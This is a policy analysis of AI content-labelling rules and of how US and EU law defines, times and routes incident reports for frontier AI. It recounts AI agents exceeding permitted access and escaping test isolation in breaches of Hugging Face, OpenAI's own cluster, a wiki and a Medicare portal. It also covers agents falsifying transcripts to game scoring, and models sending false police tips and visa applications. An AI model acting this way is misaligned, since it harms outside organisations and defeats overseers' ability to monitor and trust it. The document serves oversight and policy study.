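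Companies had the same fear about India's draft rules. They worried that they would have to label "basic enhancements", as Telecomlive's *AI labelling rules to ease burden on routine edits* calls them. The final rules exclude routine, good-faith editing such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, as long as it doesn't materially change the meaning. They cover only content that looks authentic and that people would probably mistake for a real person or event. This settles the easy cases, but Nishith Desai Associates point out that platforms still have to decide which alterations are "material", and that satire and re-enactments remain a grey area because viewers differ in what they take to be real.

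The EU gives separate duties to an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider must mark the system's output unless the edits are minor, and the deployer must judge whether the finished picture is a deepfake. This is sensible for the two news photographs, because the editor knows what was removed and why it matters. But a platform can't make that judgment automatically, which is a fair argument for not requiring platforms to make it.

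For text, the EU's labeling requirement depends on human review and editorial responsibility, regardless of how much a model wrote. A newspaper can publish an article drafted entirely by a chatbot without a label if an editor reviews it and the paper takes responsibility for it. Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The requirement still applies to sites that publish automatically without human review. Their readers most need a warning, but these sites are probably the least likely to give one. An inspector also can't tell from an article whether the editor spent an hour or ten seconds reviewing it, so under the code, signatories are expected to maintain review policies that inspectors can examine.

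### What labels do to belief

In a study published in 2025, Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and colleagues tested ten designs for AI labels on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to believe that a post was AI-made, but did not significantly change whether they said they would like, comment on or share it.

Knowing that a machine wrote something doesn't necessarily make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The argument moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, even though nearly everyone believed them.

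Altay and Gilardi (2024) got a different result with headlines. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label, but it applied to true headlines as well as false ones. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole thing without supervision. Labelling lightly edited work can therefore mislead people about how much AI did, which is a reason to take the photographers' complaint seriously.

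Labeling only some AI content may also make viewers trust the rest more. The best-known evidence concerns fact-checks, not AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) showed people true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16% for those with the warning but rose to 36% for those without it.

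On these figures, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of those headlines carry one. At Instagram's 14% labelling rate in the March audit, sharing would rise from 30% to about 33%, and at LinkedIn's 67% it would fall to about 23%. The calculation is only a rough guide to AI labels, because they are milder than a "false" stamp and people probably read less into a missing label when they seldom see one. Still, it suggests that a labelling rule with low compliance could do more harm than no rule, and that regulators should measure how much AI content carries a label before they advertise the label to the public.

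Labelling more content isn't a complete answer. Nishith Desai Associates expect Indian platforms to protect themselves by labelling too much, until users stop noticing. Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as verified, in addition to putting warnings on some false ones. People then stopped treating a missing warning as a sign of truth, and sharing of the unmarked false headlines fell to about 27%. The closest legal equivalent is California's rule for cameras and phones. From 2028, new devices must let users attach a signed record that a picture came from a camera, with basic information embedded by default. Uploading a picture could strip out that record, as it stripped the metadata from The Post's video.

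## How to define an incident that must be reported

A developer that must report serious AI incidents has to compare the law's definition with an event it may not yet understand. The existing definitions faced their first major test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. California was then the only US state with a frontier AI reporting law in force, and its officials concluded that the breach did not meet the law's threshold.

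### The breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of how well several models could hack. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

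The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in. It told the public on 21 July. There were no reports of injuries.

### Four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the definition's four categories.

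| Category | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far below this level |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
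| Deception of the developer by a frontier model | None, but three other conditions apply | Disputed |

The catastrophic-risk category comes closer to covering this incident than the table suggests. The conduct listed in the law includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. The agents did both, but the damage was too small to qualify. The law also does not count falls in share prices, so a breach that cut a company's market value by $1 billion would not qualify on that basis.

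The remaining category, deception, is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. A deception incident is reportable only if it meets three conditions: the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

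When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden anything. METR later found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. The agents did this to fool the software that scored the test. This condition was probably met, because a false record would also mislead a security team that relied on it, though a lawyer for the company could argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

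Readers of the law disagree about whether its exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to draw out deception. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. The exception exists so that researchers can try to make a model lie without having to report each time it does.

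The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena see a break-in with limited financial harm as far from an event that kills 50 people. But OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions without human direction. The definition requires an increase in risk but gives no baseline. The breach arguably qualifies if the baseline is what experts believed the day before, but if it is the danger the same models already posed, the breach only revealed an existing risk.

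*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, he was saying Governor Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the breach. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. Under that definition, no one would have had to prove deception. A developer could still have argued that the event did not demonstrably increase the risk, so Wiener's case for the older bill is good but not conclusive.

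### Why California chose a narrow definition

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. Legislators amended it in response to opposition, and one amendment limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to write a bill the governor would sign.

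There were better reasons than politics for limiting the list to a few extreme events. The harm categories are fairly easy to apply, because a company can usually tell whether somebody has died but may argue for weeks about whether a model's behaviour was alarming. The short list also follows the advice of the expert group that Newsom convened, which told lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to what people already face from older technology such as search engines.

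However, the same experts wanted incident reports to build up evidence, and categories based on harm provide it only after the harm has happened. Officials would hear about a catastrophe that killed 50 people even if the developer didn't report it, but they couldn't easily learn from the news that a model had tried something similar a year earlier and failed.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, a serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

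- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is broader than California's. Any death that an AI system causes is enough, whereas California counts a single death only if it results from interference with a model's weights or from loss of control. Property damage need not reach $1 billion. But the definition still depends on results. It is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. If the private data included personal details, the breach might have infringed data protection law. The act doesn't say whether the cost of cleaning up after an intruder is harm to property, or how high that cost must be to count as serious. DLA Piper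 reports that many in the industry criticize these terms as vague or undefined.

Two documents fill part of the gap. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding. The voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Its signatories must report when they have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. A provider that has not signed could insist that only the harms listed in the act count.

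OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as the first test of how the office will enforce the rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that this breach was reportable, because it did not clearly cause any of the listed harms.

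If the definition is based on results, chance plays a large part in whether an incident must be reported. If Hugging Face had caught the agents a day earlier, there would have been less damage to report, but their behaviour would have been just as worrying. It also matters which model escapes, because the act's duties are written for models that companies put on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part. If the internal model had escaped alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply. Lawyers already dispute how far the act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

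OpenAI's treatment of smaller incidents suggests that the doubts are real. Independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. In another case, agents turned a German wiki into a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office on either incident and infers that the company interprets its duty to report narrowly.

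OpenAI probably did not break the law by not reporting the wiki posts, since filling up a dormant website hardly counts as serious harm to property. But the attack on Hugging Face also began with agents coordinating through an unauthorised message board. A definition that requires harm works against detecting risks early, which the European Commission says is the purpose of the parallel reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

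### Facts that only an investigation can reveal

The deception category has a different problem, which Arnold and Llerena compare to the chicken and the egg. A developer must report only if the model deceived it and the event showed increased risk, but finding out whether either is true may take a full investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, about three weeks before METR's investigators published their findings about falsified records on 26 August. The investigators first arrived on 29 July, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI had the transcripts from the start, but there were more than a thousand, all extremely long, and METR had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often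 unreliable.

Early accounts can also be wrong. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring. This difference matters for a legal test of deception, because an agent trying to trick a scorer has a reason to falsify its records, while one looking for an answer sheet may not. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation, including whether an agent actively deceived people, could take weeks or months.

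A company that honestly doesn't know whether its model was deceptive can therefore decide that it has nothing to report, which gives a less honest company a reason not to find out. The European code's standard of reasonable suspicion helps only if the thing suspected is fairly concrete. An engineer can say on the first day that they suspect the company's agents entered another company's servers, but saying that they suspect "a material increase in catastrophic risk" requires a legal judgment.

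### Wider triggers

A natural fix is to cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends this. It also recommends stating explicitly that incidents count when they happen during training, evaluation or a company's own use of a model. Arnold and Llerena agree that laws should cover incidents inside companies, because developers' internal models are usually more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

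"Near miss" is too loose a term to trigger a legal duty to report. AI models often cheat on tests, and most of these episodes endanger nobody. Suppose five developers each run 10,000 agents a day, and one run in a thousand includes some attempt to get around a restriction. If every attempt counted, the state would receive 50 reports a day, or more than 18,000 a year. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review every incident report that a frontier developer submits, so the few important reports could wait behind thousands about agents that had looked at an answer file.

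The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a badly scoped reporting mechanism can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The state laws are too narrow, but a careless amendment could easily make them too broad. There is also no established model to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different and sometimes conflicting designs and goals.

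Arnold and Llerena would choose which events to report by how much the government or the public could learn from them. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without either. This is a good guide for whoever drafts the list, but using it as the legal test would bring back the old difficulty, because a developer would have to judge what officials might find surprising.

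A trigger that describes something the developer can observe would be easier to apply. OpenAI proposed one on 21 August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. A potential serious incident would be conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

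The proposal has two strengths. The word "could" means that an incident need not cause harm to be reportable, and the rest covers actions that security staff can look for in their logs. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, and the law did not change in time. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the states' definition as narrow and wrote that no breakout so far had clearly met it.

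OpenAI's wording also leaves a large gap, because it covers only attacks on third parties. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The table compares the two definitions with a simpler one that requires a report whenever an agent acts on a computer outside the limits its developer set for the task.

| Event | Current state definition | OpenAI's proposal | Acting outside set limits |
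| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Messages on the German wiki | No | Probably not | Yes, if the task did not allow posting there |
| Finding an answer file inside the test environment | No | No | No |

The simpler trigger requires no finding about the agent's intentions, and OpenAI could have applied it to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July. But the developer sets the limits, so a company that allowed its agents to go anywhere would never have to report them for exceeding their permission. The law would therefore need a minimum, such as treating any access to another organisation's computers without its consent as outside the limits. It should also count connected actions as one incident, because otherwise 700 agents attacking the same company might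 require 700 reports.

Even a well-defined reporting trigger covers only what a company notices. OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. A duty to report such events might have forced someone to escalate the finding, or the same people might still have overlooked it. This is a reason to combine a duty to report with a requirement to monitor, as OpenAI proposed.

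### Keeping the extra reports manageable

The burden of a wide definition depends on how much work each report involves. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short explanation, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a law with such light requirements can reasonably cover more events. Companies would then have to provide a more demanding report only for events in the narrow categories. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymise.

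California already has a suitable channel for reporting near misses. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and legislators could require that summary to list near misses too. But a company that carries out no assessment currently has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying reports to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for the assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer of them, or to do them badly.

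Companies may also avoid reporting because they fear a report will look like a confession. According to act legal, the European Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The regulator loses nothing by including this statement, and company lawyers can more easily recommend reporting in doubtful cases.

A list drafted today will not suit the models of 2028, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have a narrow power to refine it. An agency could add a new kind of event after it first occurs and drop one that had become routine and well understood. New York's new office may be able to do some of this, since it can add reporting requirements by regulation. California is in a weaker position because its law does not require the Department of Technology to include the definition of a critical safety incident in its annual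 review.

An agency's power to change which events must be reported should be narrow, because companies need a stable rule. If the agency could declare any event reportable after the fact, developers would protect themselves by reporting everything. Changes should apply only to later events, and companies should get enough notice to adjust their monitoring.

### Open models and agents

All these repairs assume that a large developer is watching the model. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this assumption is already out of date. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from machine to machine. By early 2026, people had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded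 ones were designed for unconstrained environments.

If such a worm escaped, the state laws might not require anyone to report it. Training a small open model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 only encourages reports about non-frontier models. The developer of an open model also can't see what people do with their copies. Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and would extend reporting to all the companies that supply and run it.

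They are right about the gap, but their solution would be difficult to apply. A compute threshold covers a few companies with legal departments, while a rule based on autonomy and tools could cover a shop that uses an agent to answer email, and its owner may not know which model the agent runs on. The reporting duty could instead start with businesses that host agents for many customers or sell agents to them, since these businesses have logs and security staff. It could also cover outside testers. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that another lab was running, and the state laws put the reporting duty on frontier developers, not on the labs that test their models.

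Victims are another source. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and concluded from evidence on its systems that an autonomous agent was responsible. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents but doesn't require officials to read the reports. California already requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, so the state could add a question to those notices about whether an AI agent appears to have been involved. Many victims won't be able to answer it, and even Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it had detected until OpenAI came forward. GovAI therefore recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.

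## How to set deadlines, recipients and follow-up for incident reports

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly quick if measured from the day it noticed. The police measured from July and complained of a delay of about two months.

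### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, an online legal database. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours.

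The EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", but the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved.

Suppose all these rules apply to one event in 2027. On 1 March an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a factory's control system, and a machine injures a worker. The developer's staff find the agent's logs on 22 March. On 12 April its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. The table shows the report's due date for each possible starting point.

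| Deadline | From the injury, 1 March | From discovery, 22 March | From the legal conclusion, 12 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 2 March | 23 March | 13 April |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 4 March | 25 March | 15 April |
| 5 days (EU code, cyberattacks) | 6 March | 27 March | 17 April |
| 15 days (California, other incidents) | 16 March | 6 April | 27 April |

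Nobody could meet deadlines that run from the injury, because they would all pass before the developer knew anything. Counting from the legal conclusion instead lets the developer choose its own deadline, since its lawyers can take as long as they like. A 72-hour rule that starts there makes the report due on 15 April, nine days later than a 15-day rule that starts at discovery.

California's wording leaves the date of discovery open to dispute. The developer found the factory break-in on 22 March, but it could argue that it did not discover a "critical safety incident" until it had established every element of the legal definition. That argument is weak when somebody is hurt, but much stronger for deception by a model, where establishing the facts can take weeks.

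Descriptions of New York's trigger have also differed. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Hochul announced the signed law that December, her office said the period ran from "determining that an incident occurred". Companies preparing for January 2027 would be wise to count from the earlier of the two points.

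Reasonable belief is the best of these triggers because the deadline starts running before the developer finishes a full investigation, but not before anyone knows about the incident. However, a company that seldom reads its logs still gets more time after an incident than one that watches them constantly, which is another reason to pair reporting with a duty to monitor. The form should also ask when the event began, when staff noticed it and when they connected it to the company's model. California's statute lists only the date of the incident, so officials can't tell from that item whether the developer met the 15-day deadline.

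A short deadline also limits the questions you can put on the form. If staff discover an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 72-hour deadline expires at 6 p.m. on Monday, so whoever is working that weekend has to be able to fill in the form.

### What goes in the report and who sees it

California and the EU code ask for very different amounts of information.

| | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
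| What the developer sends | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Under the code: dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the cause |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Under the code: an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |
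| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Power to investigate | The reporting section requires officials to review reports but gives them no power to demand logs | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |

The European approach to follow-up is better because it lets a company send an incomplete report within five days, with the understanding that a fuller one will follow. In California, the first report may be the only one, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to delay it until it is complete.

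Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a secure portal where developers and members of the public file incident reports. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments. The page does not give the number of reports received. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain little because the legal definition of an incident is so narrow. Anonymity will also be hard to provide when only a few companies are covered, since removing a developer's name hides very little if newspapers have already described the break-in it reported.

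The exemption keeps reports from journalists and competitors, but California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's reports will go to an office inside its financial regulator. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help a state that received no report of its own, although a developer might still have to file the same facts several times.

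*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report in which a California state agency recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services on the report. If the legislature agrees, it will also have to revisit the reporting deadlines, because the power to shut down a model in an emergency is of little use if officials hear about the emergency 15 days later.

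### Telling the victim

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it in September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

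A shorter deadline in the American state laws would not have prevented this. A breach that injures nobody probably would not count as a critical safety incident, and even if it did, the developer would have reported it to a state office. California's law lets officials forward reports to several American bodies but does not mention foreign governments or the victim.

A separate duty to tell the victim would be easy to state and fairly easy to obey. A developer with good reason to believe that its agent entered another organisation's computers without permission would have to tell that organisation within, say, 72 hours. Nobody would have to classify the event first. The message would need only the date, the system affected, what the agent seems to have done and a phone number.

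The duty to report also depends on someone reading the message. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* emphasises getting usable information to the right people promptly, which a public inbox doesn't do. Governments could help by publishing an address for AI incidents that staff monitor around the clock. Developers would still have to search for the right contact at a small company, but they could ask the national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on.

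### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

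The next day the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

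A rule that companies must report breakouts "immediately" would be very hard to apply. "Immediately" has no starting point, and Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The task force also had no reporting system yet. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it gave the job of creating one to Emil Michael, a senior defence official. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules but opened a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force's leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

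On 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all federal agencies, published more usable instructions. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. They define near misses separately and offer ways to report both. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

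Those practices are voluntary, and in October the federal government had not defined the demand that it called mandatory. It could combine the two by attaching the practices' careful definition to a deadline, though it would probably need a statute to enforce the result. By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the task force had adopted nothing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters.

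### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief on incident reporting makes seven recommendations. Existing law does little of what they ask.

| Recommendation | California now | EU now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | No | The code asks for near-miss data only as background to a serious incident |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The form asks about internal use, but the narrow definition still applies | Disputed for models the company has not released |
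| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | No | No |
| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | No | No |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | No | The code asks signatories to keep incident records for at least five years |
| Pilot safe harbours that reward candid, early reports | No | No, though the reporting template says that a report is not an admission |
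| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Anonymised annual summary only | Companies describe their fixes but don't have to share lessons with other developers |

Data preservation is the measure to adopt first. It costs little, doesn't require anyone to judge how serious an event is, and makes the other measures possible. If a company deletes its logs after seven days, an investigator who arrives three weeks after an incident can't reconstruct what an agent did.

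GovAI's recommendation to include training and evaluation fits the events of 2026 better than a rule that applies only after release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require reports only after deployment, so it would miss many of the year's breakouts because they happened during tests. The case for sharing lessons is also strong. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent failures and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If so, one company's account of its mistake could keep another from repeating it.

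Independent investigation is harder to arrange. It can take months, and investigators need access to models and transcripts that companies guard closely. A law would have to reserve such investigations for a few events a year and define what triggers them, such as an agent gaining control of another organisation's servers.

Companies object that a candid report is evidence against them. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Companies have reason to worry. On 3 December the Justice Department said in a memo that it would investigate and prosecute AI misconduct, and that companies should detect and fix problems quickly, as Smalley reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing certain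 information about cyber threats is also due to expire on 11 December.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back in stages if they report in good faith. A bond would suit a voluntary scheme, though it would have to be very large to influence companies of this size.

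Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a broader objection. It praises the state for choosing disclosure over technical requirements, which leaves room for experiment. That is a better argument against approval before release than against wider reporting, because a company can report a near miss and keep experimenting.

### Sorting the reports

Triage means deciding which reports need attention first. It will matter more if Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are right that incidents will become more frequent and more serious. They generally favor trusting companies to manage risks and having officials verify the companies' claims, so triage has to leave time for checking reports as well as reading them.

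How quickly officials should act on a report depends on what they can still change. If an agent may still be running, or the victim doesn't know about the incident, someone should call the developer the same day. If other companies probably have the same weakness, officials should warn them within a few days. The remaining reports can wait for a regular review that looks for patterns.

Three yes-or-no questions on the form could do much of this sorting: whether the agent is still active, whether the company has told everyone affected, and whether the weakness is in software that others use. The answer to the second question alone would have made the Medicare breach a top priority, even though the damage was minor. The four items that California law requires in a report don't cover any of these questions.

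### A cyber reporting rule that covered too much

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in areas such as energy, banking and health care to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the law covers, and the duties don't apply until the agency finishes its rule.

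In its April 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities and produce 210,525 reports over eleven years, or about two reports for every three entities. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. That is around $12,000 a report, but the average is misleading because much of industry's cost would come from reading the rule and working out whether it applied.

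Business groups and some of the lawmakers who had worked on the act commented that the proposal covered too many companies and too many minor incidents. Other commenters said the form required too much information while a company's security staff were still dealing with the intruder. Many wanted one report to satisfy several agencies. A 2023 government review had found 45 federal cyber reporting requirements already in effect.

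The act required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the act passed. It said it needed time to reduce the burden and the overlap. On 12 November 2026, the White House task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes.

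The cost objection is much weaker for frontier AI because the laws cover so few companies. If ten large developers each filed 50 reports a year at $12,000 per report, the total would be $6 million, or $600,000 per developer, and each developer has revenue above $500 million. The burden would be closer to CIRCIA's if lawmakers extended the duty to every business that uses an agent, because thousands of businesses with nothing to report would still have to study the rule to confirm that.

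CIRCIA's treatment of liability is worth copying because a company loses little by reporting an incident but doesn't escape responsibility for the harm. Nobody can use a report as evidence in court or sue a company for having submitted it, and regulators can't base an enforcement action solely on what it contains. But the company's underlying logs and emails get no new protection, so a victim can still use them to prove the same facts.

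### Crash reports without a denominator

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, used its existing powers to order manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of receiving notice and update each report ten days later.

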